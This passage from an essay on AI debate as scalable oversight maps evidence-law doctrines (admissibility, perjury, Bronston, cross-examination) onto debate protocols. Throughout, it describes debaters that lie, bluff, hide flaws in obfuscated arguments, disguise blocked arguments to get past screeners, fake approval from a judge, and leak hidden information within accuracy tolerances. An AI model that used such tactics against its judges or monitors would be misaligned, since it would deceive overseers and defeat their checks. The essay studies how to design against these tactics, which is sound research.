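One of these is character evidence, which Rule 404 bars anyone from using to prove that a person acted in keeping with their character on a particular occasion. A prosecutor can't argue that the defendant probably committed this burglary because they committed one before. But the prosecutor may use the earlier burglary for another purpose, such as showing that the defendant knew how to open that type of safe. Past crimes often make a new one more likely, so the usual justification for the rule is that jurors would give them too much weight, or would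 punish the defendant for the old offence.

In a debate, the equivalent would be a critic saying that the defender lost its last three debates. It isn't obvious that a protocol should copy the ban. A developer may have records of thousands of debates by the same model, and the model's error rate across them could be quite informative, much more so than three losses picked out by the critic.

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. The rules generally bar it, with a long list of exceptions. If a witness reports that a neighbour saw the defendant's car, the jury can't watch anyone question the neighbour. The defender's security audit would raise the same problem even if it had taken place, because the auditor isn't there to say whether it covered renaming. The solver in the DeepMind experiment that wrote comments in the voice of a judge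 or critic was also relying on somebody else's supposed approval. A screener could remove all reported approvals without working out which were fake.

Rule 702 requires the side calling an expert to show the court that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help, the testimony rests on enough facts, the methods are reliable, and the expert has applied them reliably. Before 2023, some courts left doubts about reliability for the jury to weigh. Judicature's *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* explains that the amendment makes reliability a condition of admission. The amendment also requires courts to exclude an opinion that overstates what the method can support, such as a forensic expert's claim of a zero error rate.

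A debate could require similar groundwork. In the design Bowman described, debaters should back factual claims with something the judge can check, such as a scientific paper or code the judge can run. Rule 702 makes the court check reliability before the jury hears the expert, but in Bowman's design the debate's judge does the checking.

Courts are having trouble applying these categories to AI. Furman (2026), who chairs the federal committee, explains in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on an AI tool but may not cover a witness who only operated the tool. The committee drafted a Rule 707 that would apply the same reliability conditions and ordinarily require an expert to explain the system. In May 2026 it decided to study the draft further. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that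 officials are moving closer to shelving the whole project.

The committee doubts that hearsay law can fill the gap, since the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin does look to hearsay for a solution. In an abstract posted in Solum's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he warns that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. A debater that cites another model's agreement creates much the same problem. The protocol could at least require the other model to answer the opponent's questions, although its answers might not reveal how it reached its conclusion.

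### Precise rules and open standards

Lawyers distinguish a precise rule, which takes little judgement to apply, from an open standard, which calls for weighing. The federal code has both, and its standards tilt in different directions:

| Evidence | When a court admits it |
|---|---|
| Relevant evidence in general (Rule 403) | Unless the dangers substantially outweigh its value |
| A testifying defendant's serious past crime, to suggest that the defendant is dishonest (Rule 609) | Only if its value outweighs the prejudice |
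| A conviction more than ten years old, for the same purpose (Rule 609) | Only if its value substantially outweighs the prejudice, and the other side gets notice |
| A witness's religious beliefs, to attack or support the witness's honesty (Rule 610) | Never |

The second row covers crimes that didn't involve dishonesty. Courts admit convictions for fraud and similar offences without any balancing, unless they are old.

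An open standard can cover a trick that nobody foresaw, but the person applying it may have the same weakness as the jury. Furman reports that many courts had misapplied the balancing test for defendants' prior convictions. They admitted convictions for crimes similar to the one on trial, which are especially likely to make a jury think the defendant did it again. Higher courts rarely corrected this, because a defendant can appeal the ruling only after testifying. The committee has recommended changing the test to "substantially outweighs".

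The committee also had to fix the ten-year limit. The rule said when the ten years started but not when they ended, so different courts used different end dates, such as the indictment, the start of the trial or the day of the testimony. The committee chose the start of the trial, partly because that date would be hardest for the parties to manipulate.

Debate designers can write precise rules against manoeuvres they have already seen. Tanford (1989), in *Political-Choice Approach to Limiting Prejudicial Evidence*, counts unfair surprise as a kind of prejudice because it upsets the balance between the two sides. Rule 403 doesn't mention surprise, but other rules require advance notice of certain evidence. In one debate, a critic learned to agree with a solution until the solver could no longer reply, and then object. A rule against new objections in closing statements would prevent this.

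Precise rules also exclude things their authors never meant to exclude. The software company might require every alleged flaw to come with an input that anyone can run. This would remove most of the forty warnings, but also a true report that the program mixes up files when ten thousand customers use it at once, if the critic can't reproduce the problem on the engineer's laptop.

### Training debaters or screening their arguments

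In 2020, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, proposed applying evidence law to AI debate. It argued that courts have long experience with high-stakes contests before fallible human deciders, so their rules are a useful guide to which arguments cause trouble. Parliaments and elections also have high-stakes debates, it said, but with fewer restrictions and less interest in finding the truth. The post suggested either training AI debaters to avoid certain kinds of argument or having a mediator remove those arguments before the judge sees them.

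Developers could train debaters to follow the rules by deducting reward for each violation, as the DeepMind team did for overlong critiques. Debaters would then stop wasting turns on forbidden arguments, and the developer might not need a screener once the system is in use. But something has to detect violations during training, and a debater can learn to disguise a forbidden argument instead of giving it up. Merely telling debaters to follow the rules seems weak, since the critic instructed to act as an "Honest Broker" attacked almost everything.

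A screener acts on the argument itself, whatever the debater has learned. But the debater may lose nothing when an argument is blocked, so it can keep rewording the argument until a version gets through. The protocol could count blocked words against the debater's limit, or impose penalties like those courts use for dishonesty. Developers could also run the screener during training, so that blocked arguments can't win verdicts and debaters are less likely to learn them.

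The proposal reports no experiment, and one commenter doubted its premise, arguing that evidence rules may have evolved to serve the legal system's many purposes and that the people who wrote them may have been wrong about which evidence leads to bad verdicts. The proposal's author replied that the rules mostly do aim at truth. Rule 102 states that aim, the low bar for relevance fits it, and most exclusions make sense as responses to people's faulty weighing of evidence. Privileges, such as attorney-client privilege, are an exception, and courts interpret them narrowly for that reason.

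This reply is broadly convincing, but the exceptions would matter to anyone copying the rules. Under Rule 407, if somebody repairs a hazard after an accident, an injured person can't use the repair to prove negligence. One common reason is that people would otherwise be afraid to make repairs. The software engineer doesn't need to worry about discouraging repairs. If the supplier quietly fixed the renaming check last week, the fix is some of the best evidence that the check was broken, and a protocol that copied Rule 407 would exclude it.

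The reader's point about mistaken rule-makers is harder for courts to answer because they seldom learn the true answer in a case. Developers with an AI judge can test a rule on questions whose answers they know. To find *m*, they can run the judge on the same debate with and without a certain kind of story and compare the odds it gives. To estimate *t*, they can count how often critics find such a story for unsafe programs and for safe ones. If critics find one for 60 in 100 unsafe programs and 40 in 100 safe ones, the estimate of *t* is 1.5. If the judge multiplies its odds by 6 on hearing one, there is a case for excluding such stories.

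### Whether screening has to come first

A protocol could let the judge read a bad argument and then tell the judge to ignore it, instead of hiding it. Courts do this when a witness blurts out something inadmissible, but they try to avoid having to. Rule 103 requires them, as far as practicable, to keep even a hint of inadmissible evidence from the jury, and Rule 104 provides for some arguments about admissibility to be held where the jury can't hear them.

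*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts in the direction it favored, and telling jurors to disregard it did not effectively remove its influence. Appeals courts have nevertheless continued to treat such instructions as a sufficient safeguard, according to *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*

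According to *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence*, an order to disregard evidence can strengthen its effect, but some jurors try so hard to obey that they lean too far towards the defendant. A protocol therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that the judge will always keep a fixed share of it, such as half. The reason for the exclusion also matters. In a 1997 experiment, jurors complied when they learned that the evidence was not credible, but not when the court had excluded it on a legal technicality. If an engineer has already read about the invented audit, "nobody can find this audit" will probably help more than "this document is inadmissible".

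The screener should therefore probably check debaters' statements before a human judge sees them. With an AI judge, screening can wait until the debate is over, because developers can delete the offending passage and give the cleaned transcript to a fresh copy of the model, which has no memory of it. The nearest equivalent in court is a mistrial and a new jury, which is slow and expensive. For late screening to work, the screener must also remove later replies that repeat the deleted claim. Any note that something was deleted should go too, since it might lead the judge to guess what it was.

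### The case for letting everything in

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, wanted to abolish most exclusionary rules and have courts hear all relevant evidence unless getting it would cause too much expense, delay or distress. Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, defended a similar view in *Truth, Error, and Criminal Law* (2006). Supporters of this approach, known as free proof, point out that every exclusion discards information, and that legal systems trust jurors with very hard questions while assuming they can't cope with a defendant's criminal record. They also argue that if jurors give a piece of evidence too much weight, the other side can explain why it deserves less.

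The calculation about the vivid story doesn't refute this, since it rests on the assumption that the engineer would treat a 1.5 as a 6. If the defender could persuade the engineer to treat it as a 2, hearing the story would be better than not hearing it. The case for free proof therefore looks strongest where opponents are good at showing how much weight evidence deserves, and a developer could measure that before banning anything.

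The argument is weaker for trained debaters, however. Witnesses in an ordinary trial report what they saw, and some of it is misleading by accident. A debater optimised to win will look for evidence that the judge overrates, so the evidence that reaches the judge will be worse than average. The forum post *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* compares this to a market that efficiently supplies what consumers mistakenly want. Blocking one kind of argument may therefore just make debaters switch to the next most effective kind, which is an improvement only if that kind misleads the judge less.

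A misleading item can also be corrected by adding context instead of excluding it. Under Rule 106, when one side introduces part of a statement, the other can require any further part that in fairness belongs with it. In a debate about a story, a debater could answer a misleading quotation with the sentence that follows it, which would give the judge more information and reduce the distortion. Under Rule 103, a party that wants to challenge an exclusion is also expected to tell the court what the evidence would have been. If a screener kept a similar record of what it excluded, someone could check later whether it was removing sound arguments.

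### Manipulating the screener

A screener that applies a standard like Rule 403 has to estimate how much an item proves and how it will affect the judge. A screener that could do this reliably for every argument could decide the debate in the judge's place. In practice, screeners would have to make narrower decisions, such as whether a quotation appears in the source or whether a test input produces the result the critic claims.

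The more discretion the screener has, the more a debater gains by influencing it. It sees material the judge doesn't, so a frightening story kept from the judge can still sway it. Debaters may also learn to misuse the rules. A critic could object that every sound reply is confusing or repetitive, and win by getting the defender's best arguments excluded. Using a different model as screener would help if its weaknesses differed from the judge's, but two models trained on similar data may have quite a few in common.

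A word limit avoids this problem because nobody can dispute a word count. It is a crude admissibility rule that, like Rule 403, limits wasted time and repetition, but it ignores the value of what debaters say. A 150-word limit excludes a sound objection that takes 300 words to explain but easily admits an invented quotation. A court can give a witness another hour if the testimony justifies it, but a fixed limit has no such exception, and adding one would require somebody to decide when to grant it.

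## Duties of honesty, disclosure duties and penalties

Courts, like screeners, can't check everything a speaker says. A judge can keep an unreliable document from the jury, but nobody can check whether a witness's answer is true before the witness gives it. So the law also requires people who speak in court to be honest, and punishes those who break that duty.

### What the law requires

Under the main federal perjury statute, *18 U.S. Code § 1621*, a witness commits perjury by wilfully making a material statement under oath that the witness does not believe to be true. A statement is material, roughly, if it could affect the decision. Honest mistakes and lies about irrelevant matters are therefore not perjury. The penalty for perjury is a fine, up to five years in prison, or both, according to Counsel Stack's *18 U.S.C. § 1621*.

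Lawyers argue rather than testify, so a separate rule covers their honesty. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3 sets out a duty of candour, or honesty, towards the court, and most US states have adopted some version of it. Kansas Courts' *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal* bars lawyers from knowingly making a false statement to the court or offering evidence they know to be false. A lawyer who later learns that a witness's evidence was false must first urge the client in private to correct it. If that fails, the lawyer must do whatever is needed to put it right, including telling the court.

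The rule still lets lawyers present a largely one-sided case. A lawyer may offer evidence that they suspect, but don't know, is false. They must tell the court about a binding statute or precedent against their client if the other side has missed it, but they don't normally have to volunteer damaging facts, because finding those is the opponent's job. However, if the other side doesn't attend a hearing, such as an application for an emergency order, the lawyer must reveal every material fact they know, including the damaging ones.

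An opponent can find damaging facts only with access to the evidence. In US civil cases, each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses before trial, and a party that holds something back may lose the right to use it. Prosecutors have a further duty under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). John Brady admitted taking part in a murder but said his companion had done the killing. The prosecution withheld a statement in which the companion admitted to the killing. The Supreme Court held that withholding evidence favourable to the accused violates due process if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, even when the prosecutor acted in good faith.

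A judge can fine or jail people for contempt of court, sometimes on the spot, if they disobey an order or disrupt the proceedings. Contempt mostly enforces procedure. Punishing a lie on the witness stand usually requires a separate perjury prosecution.

Each of these has a plausible counterpart in an AI protocol:

| In court | In an AI protocol |
|---|---|
| Perjury | A penalty for a factual claim that the opponent refutes |
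| The ban on offering false evidence | Software that checks quotations against the source |
| The duty to correct a false statement | A debater must withdraw a claim it finds to be wrong |
| Pre-trial disclosure | Both debaters get the same material before they start |
| The *Brady* duty | A debater that alone holds some evidence must reveal whatever counts against its side |
| Contempt | An immediate deduction for breaking a procedural rule, such as refusing to answer a question |

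An AI debater argues a case and also vouches for the facts, so it acts as both lawyer and witness. The closest human equivalent is a lawyer who represents themselves in court. *Candor in Context* argues that such a lawyer owes the full duty of candour, because the court needs to rely on what lawyers tell it, whoever the client is. The paper acknowledges a competing view.

Perjury and Rule 3.3 both depend on what the speaker believed. A jury infers belief from a person's motives and conduct, but developers have no well-tested way to establish what a model believed about a particular line of code in the middle of an argument. The easiest solution is to ignore belief and penalise every refuted claim, but that punishes honest mistakes along with lies.

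### Checking quotations

Quotation checks don't require knowing what a debater believes, and debate experiments already use them. The software that Khan and colleagues used searches the story for the exact words a debater puts between quotation markers, and the judge is told to trust only quotations that match. Invented quotations still reach the judge, because the check labels them rather than excluding them, although a stricter protocol could delete them. The software catches every invented quotation between the markers, but it also flags an honest debater's quotation if it omits a comma.

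Verifying a quotation establishes only that the words are in the source. The defender of the file-storage program could accurately quote the line that checks a file name without mentioning that the line runs only when a customer uploads a file. In the New York experiment, human consultants quoted more of the story per round than two debaters did between them (402 characters against 362), yet consultants defending a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Judges saw more genuine evidence than in the debates but reached worse verdicts, because one side had chosen all of it.

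Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants quoted so much because a lone consultant's claims aren't very credible without quotations. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible when the opponent can't refute it, even without quotations.

### Giving both sides the same material

An opponent's silence supports a claim only if the opponent could have refuted it. Both debaters in the New York experiment could read the whole story, while the judge saw about 3.5% of it in an average debate. If only the defender of the storage program can see the log of past failures, the engineer can't infer anything from the critic's silence about the log.

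Debaters also need access to evidence early enough to answer it. Michael and colleagues list "trial by ambush", in which an advocate keeps evidence secret so that the opponent can't prepare for it, among the standard complaints about adversarial litigation. An AI debater can read new evidence quickly, but it can't respond if it has no turns left. A protocol could require both sides to file their evidence before the opening statements and allow later additions only if the opponent still has a turn to answer them.

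Where equal access is possible, it seems better than a *Brady* duty. *Brady* relies on prosecutors to identify evidence that would help the defence, and the defence may never learn that something is missing. A developer can usually give both debaters the whole file. Using the same model on both sides, which Michael and colleagues propose to even out skill and information, also helps equalise what the debaters know from training.

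That leaves evidence the debaters create themselves. Suppose the defender runs fifty tests of the renaming function and reports the forty-nine that passed. The critic has no reason to ask about the fiftieth. If the system that runs the tests records all of them and sends the record to both sides, the defender cannot leave one out.

A duty to volunteer contrary evidence matters most when there is no opponent. Rule 3.3's exception for one-sided hearings fits consultancy almost exactly, and it addresses hidden evidence, the most common cause of error there. But without an opponent, nobody is well placed to notice a breach. The Kansas commentary gives the court "an affirmative responsibility" to treat the absent party fairly, though a judge who hasn't read the story can do little to fulfill it.

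### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a lie is worth *G* to a debater if nobody detects it. The opponent exposes it with probability *p*, and an exposed lie costs the debater *S*. Compared with saying nothing, the average payoff from lying is

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pS*.

Lying therefore has a negative expected value when *pS* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*. If opponents expose one lie in ten and *G* is 1, the penalty *S* must exceed 9.

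Now suppose that 2% of honest claims are also penalized, because the debater made a mistake or the opponent made a true claim look false. With a penalty of 9, a debater loses an average of 0.02 × 9 = 0.18 per honest claim, or 1.8 over ten such claims, which is nearly twice what it would gain from a successful lie. It will therefore do better by withholding from the judge any true point worth less than 0.18 to its case.

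| Chance that the opponent exposes a lie | Penalty must exceed | Average cost of that penalty per honest claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1.98 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.002 |

Better detection achieves far more than harsher punishment, because it both deters lies and makes honesty less burdensome. Chief Justice Burger's Supreme Court opinion in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) repeats Montesquieu's observation that France punished perjury with death and England only with the pillory. Montesquieu attributed the difference to the English letting the accused call witnesses, which made a false witness less dangerous there. France compensated for a low *p* with a very large *S*.

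The calculation so far assumes that the debater could have kept quiet. If it has to say something, its alternative to lying is an honest claim, which may also be penalised. If a share *f* of honest claims is penalised, and an honest claim has no other effect on the debater's payoff, deterring lies requires a penalty above (1 − *p*)*G*/(*p* − *f*), which is 0.9/0.08, or 11.25. When the opponent can get honest claims penalised as often as lies, *p* − *f* is zero and no penalty deters lying.

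Irving and colleagues originally proposed that a debater caught misleading the judge should lose the debate. The more likely a debater is to lose anyway, the milder this penalty is. Suppose an undetected lie raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points. A debater with an even chance of winning risks 50 points, so lying improves its chances only if the probability of exposure is below 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. A debater with a 10% chance risks only 10 points, so lying improves its chances until the probability of exposure reaches about 67%. Debaters defending the wrong answer will often have a low chance of winning. During training, a developer can correct for this by penalizing an exposed lie more heavily than an ordinary defeat.

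Michael and colleagues dropped the automatic defeat and told judges simply to estimate which answer was correct, because honest debaters sometimes misread the story and judges couldn't always tell whether somebody had lied. Judges still tended to rule heavily against a debater caught in an obvious lie. This occasionally went wrong, as when a dishonest debater convinced the judge that the honest one was lying. At least one honest debater also lied on purpose, thinking it was the best way to win. The researchers expect the norm of punishing exposed lies to become more useful as debaters improve, which makes sense if better debaters make fewer honest mistakes and so lower *f*.

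Letting debaters withdraw mistaken claims would also reduce the burden on honest debaters. A debater that faces the same penalty whether it withdraws a false claim or defends it has an incentive to keep defending it. Under the D.C. Bar's published version of Rule 3.3, a lawyer need not correct a false statement if the correction would reveal a client's secrets. Kansas's version has no such exception, and a debater doesn't need one because it has no client to protect. But if withdrawal never carried a penalty, a debater could try out lies and withdraw only the ones its opponent noticed. A small penalty for withdrawing a claim before it is challenged, and the full penalty afterward, would largely prevent this.

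### Penalties in training

A witness can weigh a prison sentence without having served one, but training changes a model through the rewards and penalties that its own attempts receive. If opponents expose one lie in ten and a model tries eight lies in a batch, all eight go undetected 43% of the time, and that batch reinforces lying. The occasional large penalty has to outweigh this reinforcement. On average it does if *S* is big enough, but the learning will be noisy.

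The larger difficulty is that *p* falls during training. Suppose one lie in ten is an invented document, which opponents always expose, and the other nine concern matters that opponents can never check. The average detection rate is 10%, as before. A penalty of 9 strongly deters invented documents, but even a penalty of 900 would have no effect on the uncheckable lies. Training will eliminate the invented documents and reinforce any uncheckable lies that win, leaving *p* close to zero.

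The developer sees only that fewer lies are being exposed, which could mean either that the debaters have become honest or that they have learned to evade the routine check. One way to tell is to audit a sample of claims by a slower, more expensive method and keep the results out of the reward. If the audits find as many false claims as before, the debaters have not become more honest.

This argument is based on incentives rather than on an experiment with penalties for lying, but it is consistent with DeepMind's critic bluffing when its judge was weak.

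Michael and colleagues warn against training only with models that have already learned to be honest. Effective dishonest tactics might appear later, in more capable systems, before honest debaters have practised countering them. Penalties that remove crude lies early in training might have a similar effect, since the honest side would have fewer lies to practise countering.

### A true answer that misled the questioner

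Penalties for false claims don't cover misleading statements that are true. The best-known legal example is *Bronston*. Samuel Bronston owned a company that made films in Europe. After the company sought an arrangement with its creditors, a creditor's lawyer questioned him under oath. The lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and Bronston truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had any, and Bronston answered that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months.

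That was true as well. But Bronston had also held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, with deposits and cheques totalling more than $180,000. The lawyer didn't follow up. A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, and a divided appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that a half-truth can be a lie by implication when a witness deliberately gives it in place of the answer that a proper question called for.

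The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Burger accepted that Bronston's answer implied he had had no personal account, and that it might have been "shrewdly calculated to evade". But the statute covers what a witness states, and Bronston had stated nothing false. He had answered a question about himself by talking about the company, which should have alerted the lawyer, and one more question would have settled the matter. Burger also worried that honest witnesses, who often miss the question when they are nervous, might be afraid to testify if a jury could later decide that they had meant to mislead.

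The trial judge had compared Bronston to someone who says they entered a shop five times when they had entered it fifty. Burger rejected the comparison because "five" answers the question, so the questioner has no reason to ask again. He also doubted that the answer was even technically true.

If the defender of the storage program is asked about renaming and answers that the program checks every name at upload, it does what Bronston did. The critic's remedy is to notice the evasion and ask again. A protocol could make this easier by requiring debaters to begin each answer with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". An evasive debater would then have to either give an informative answer or make a claim that its opponent can refute. The rules of cross-examination determine how much further the questioning can go.

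*Perjury by Omission* criticises the Court's ruling for leaving the questioner to extract the truth from a witness who deliberately withholds it. In the actual hearing, a professional lawyer missed the evasion. Some of the Court's reasons also apply less to AI debaters, which can't be frightened out of testifying. But they can still learn to say very little if the protocol punishes them whenever a statement implies something false.

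A footnote in Burger's opinion may be the most useful part of it for debate. It notes that fraud law, unlike perjury law, punishes people who create a false impression by selecting true statements, because the person accused of fraud usually chose and arranged those statements. In court, the lawyers and the judge largely control how much a witness reveals. A debater chooses and arranges everything in its opening statement, so the stricter fraud standard would fit it better than the perjury standard. But somebody would have to decide what a set of true statements implied, and mistakes about that would make honesty less rewarding.

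### When the verdict is right as well

Bronston's questioner could in principle have noticed that the reply didn't answer the question. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) consider debaters whose reports are accurate enough to satisfy the protocol and lead to the correct verdict, but who can still choose what else the judge learns.

One example is a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can show that it is by choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance is the cause. The debate isn't about the cause, so the opponent may have no reason to contest it. The verdict is correct and no penalty for false claims applies, but the judge may then blame the maintenance crew.

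Holland and colleagues prove their formal results in a mathematical model of debate. One debater works through a long computation and reports, at each step, how likely a certain outcome is. The other, the cross-examiner, can challenge a report, and the judge then checks only that step. Reports need only be accurate to within a tolerance. Holland and colleagues prove that, within this tolerance, the transcript can convey information about an unrelated question, that this information can build up over many rounds, and that the reporting debater's chance of winning may hardly change.

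They argue that adding a reward for accuracy may not be enough, because a debater's gain from pursuing another aim can offset the reward. In the deterrence calculation, that gain would be part of *G*. A developer who doesn't know about the other aim can set *S* high enough only by luck.

One proposal lets the cross-examiner challenge a single report or object that the recent reports, taken together, lean persistently in one direction. If it objects to a lean, the judge checks every step in that stretch of the debate. Small random errors tend to cancel out over many rounds but a steady lean does not, so the judge can detect a smaller lean by checking a longer stretch. Detecting a lean half as large takes about four times as many rounds. In the model, a debater that reports without any lean still wins at least 60% of the time when its claim is correct, while one whose lean is large enough for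 the new check to detect wins at most once in 150 debates.

The judge has to do the extra checking, although the original protocol was designed to save the judge's time. The guarantee covers only the kind of persistent lean that Holland and colleagues analysed, not everything a transcript might convey, and they haven't tested it with AI debaters. The guarantee also requires each report to have a correct value, so that the cross-examiner can measure how far the reports lean away from it. In the debate about the bridge, there is no correct proportion of evidence about maintenance.

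## Cross-examination and rules against arguments too tangled to check

Samuel Bronston's questioner needed to ask only one more question, but a follow-up question helps only if the witness answers it directly. In late 2019, OpenAI researchers ran debates between people to see how dishonest debaters avoid direct answers, and they changed the rules each time they found a new evasion. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the experiments in *Writeup*.

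The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Two debaters who understood the physics argued before a judge who didn't. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. This is a harder test than outperforming consultancy, because it requires honesty to have a large and systematic advantage.

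### How people won with wrong answers

In the early debates, people wrote whatever they liked. These debates didn't work reliably, even with very capable judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The other side asked what that meant, then asked its own question. Judges lost track of which questions still needed an answer.

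Some dishonest debaters won by dividing up the problem in a misleading way. Each of their claims was true, but together the claims led to the wrong answer. Their honest opponents spent the debate attacking this way of dividing the problem instead of explaining the right one.

The team responded with a fixed structure. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, made up of two to four claims in at most 250 characters, and then each lists objections to the other's argument. A debater may concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the whole subject of the next round. The rounds continue until the judge has only a very narrow question to decide, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

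This made it harder to change the subject, but dishonest debaters then relied on ambiguity. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air inside it. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but water would spill only if the combined displacement of the ice and air increased, which it doesn't. Whichever step the opponent attacked, the debater could choose the meaning that made that step true. Explaining the switch in 250 characters was difficult, and judges didn't reliably follow the explanation. Judges also couldn't rule against everyone who was ambiguous, because honest debaters had to be brief too and could be ambiguous as a result.

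### Questioning a copy that hasn't heard the rest

The remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a debater to commit it to specific claims that can be checked against each other. In this version, the opponent questions a copy of the debater from just after it wrote the claim. The copy has no information about which step later came under attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. Each question and each answer is limited to 200 characters. The judge doesn't see the questioning, but the opponent can then quote an exchange in its argument.

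In the iceberg debate, the honest side asks a copy whether "displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and air. If the copy says the ice alone, the honest side attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says the ice and air, the honest side attacks the claim that displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the honest side quotes the contradiction. A copy could also refuse to answer, in which case the researchers hoped quoting the refusal would be enough.

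Courts keep witnesses apart for a similar reason. Rule 615 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the judge, if either side asks, to send witnesses out of the courtroom so that they can't hear each other testify. Two friends with a false alibi may have agreed to say they had dinner together without agreeing on who paid. If the second friend hasn't heard the first say who paid, they may contradict each other.

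Perhaps an even closer comparison is a deposition, in which a lawyer questions a witness under oath before the trial. If the witness tells a different story in court, the lawyer can read out the earlier answer. But the witness still remembers the deposition and can prepare an explanation. A developer can remove the later messages from a model's input, whereas a court can't erase a person's memory. Rule 615 also lets parties to the case stay in the room, although they may have the strongest reason to adjust their stories.

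Agreement between separated witnesses is better evidence of the truth than agreement between copies of a model. Two people who saw the same event have separate memories, so their agreement is some evidence that they are right. Two copies of a model share the same mistakes, so their agreement shows only that the model has a settled answer. That is enough to stop the model from switching meanings, but not to establish that the answer is true.

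Under the 2019 rules, a debater could ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. This makes inconsistency easy to expose. A dishonest debater that gives the damaging answer 20% of the time has an 89% chance of giving it at least once in ten attempts. But an honest debater that misspeaks 5% of the time also has a 40% chance of giving at least one bad answer in ten. The judge should therefore probably see all ten answers.

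People can't be copied, so the researchers suggested teams of two. A teammate who had left the room would see the debate only up to the original claim and answer the same question. If a debater accused an opponent of changing its story, the accuser's own teammate would try to tell which of the two answers came from the person who had been outside. A correct guess would win the debate for the accuser's team. A reader noticed that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of winning should make the accusation, whether or not it believed it. The researchers hadn't tested the rule, and a test would probably have exposed this flaw quickly.

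Barnes and colleagues thought that training AI systems under cross-examination might not settle, because the game might have no equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies at which both sides would settle. A dishonest debater benefits when its opponent can't predict its answers, but those answers have to match the ones its own copies give. If the opponent is also a copy of the same model, the debater can't easily do both.

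### Other loopholes and the rules that closed them

Over the following year, the team added more rules. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, list these among others:

| How a dishonest debater could win | New rule |
|---|---|
| It makes true claims that together give a false impression | The opponent can make the overall inference the subject of the next round |
| It keeps returning to the same point so that the debate never ends | A debater pays part of its score to choose the next subject |
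| It claims 99.99% confidence when 98% is correct | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities instead of for winning |

The last row concerns a flaw in scoring debaters by how often they win. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater that says 99.99% will look better than the honest one 98 times out of 100. Training debaters to win as often as possible would therefore teach overconfidence. Under a suitable scoring rule, the overconfident debater loses more in the other two cases than it gains in the 98.

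### One wrong step in a thousand

The researchers had no rule against obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither the opponent nor the judge can locate at reasonable cost.

Suppose the defender of the file-storage program offers an argument of 1,000 steps that renaming is safe, and exactly one step is wrong. The critic has seen many similar programs leak and is rightly confident that this one does too, but it can't produce an input that proves it. It would have to check 500 steps for an even chance of finding the flaw and 900 for a 90% chance. But a debate that narrows to one small question examines only one step. If the critic picks that step at random, then in 999 cases out of 1,000 the engineer sees a correct step and rules for the defender.

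The critic can truthfully say there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument of 1,000 steps, and the engineer would see almost the same debate, because nearly every step of a flawed argument is also correct. If judges accept the critic's general doubt, no long argument can succeed, and if they reject it, debaters learn to hide errors in long arguments.

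A debater can construct an obfuscated argument without knowing where its flaw is. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true and that neither side can settle. It then asserts that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these assertions is false, because if A is true, it doesn't imply the false claim F, and if A is false, the first assertion is false. The debater then splits each assertion in two in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions. Exactly one is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them.

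Another of Barnes and Christiano's examples uses RSA-2048, a very large number that computers can easily show isn't prime, although nobody knew its factors. A debater who wants to argue that it has no factors picks a suitable dividing line, then claims that there are none below the line and none above it. An opponent who could reliably say which claim is false could find the factors. They doubt that this trick would fool a judge, who can see that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime.

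The physics puzzles are more worrying because the dishonest arguments looked ordinary. Barnes found an early case while arguing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water further. She knew that without friction they had to squirt equally far, since otherwise a perpetual motion machine would be possible. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe squirts further, and she couldn't say which step of that argument was wrong.

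Banning long arguments in which every step has to hold would also exclude honest ones. In the physics debates, two honest arguments each had about 30 steps even though less than half of either had been written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final question, and Barnes and Christiano thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

The researchers concluded that, as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They were a small group and hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. But the tactic needs little skill and relies on steps that look true, so penalties for refuted claims would rarely apply to it.

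### The 2018 theorem as a rule of procedure

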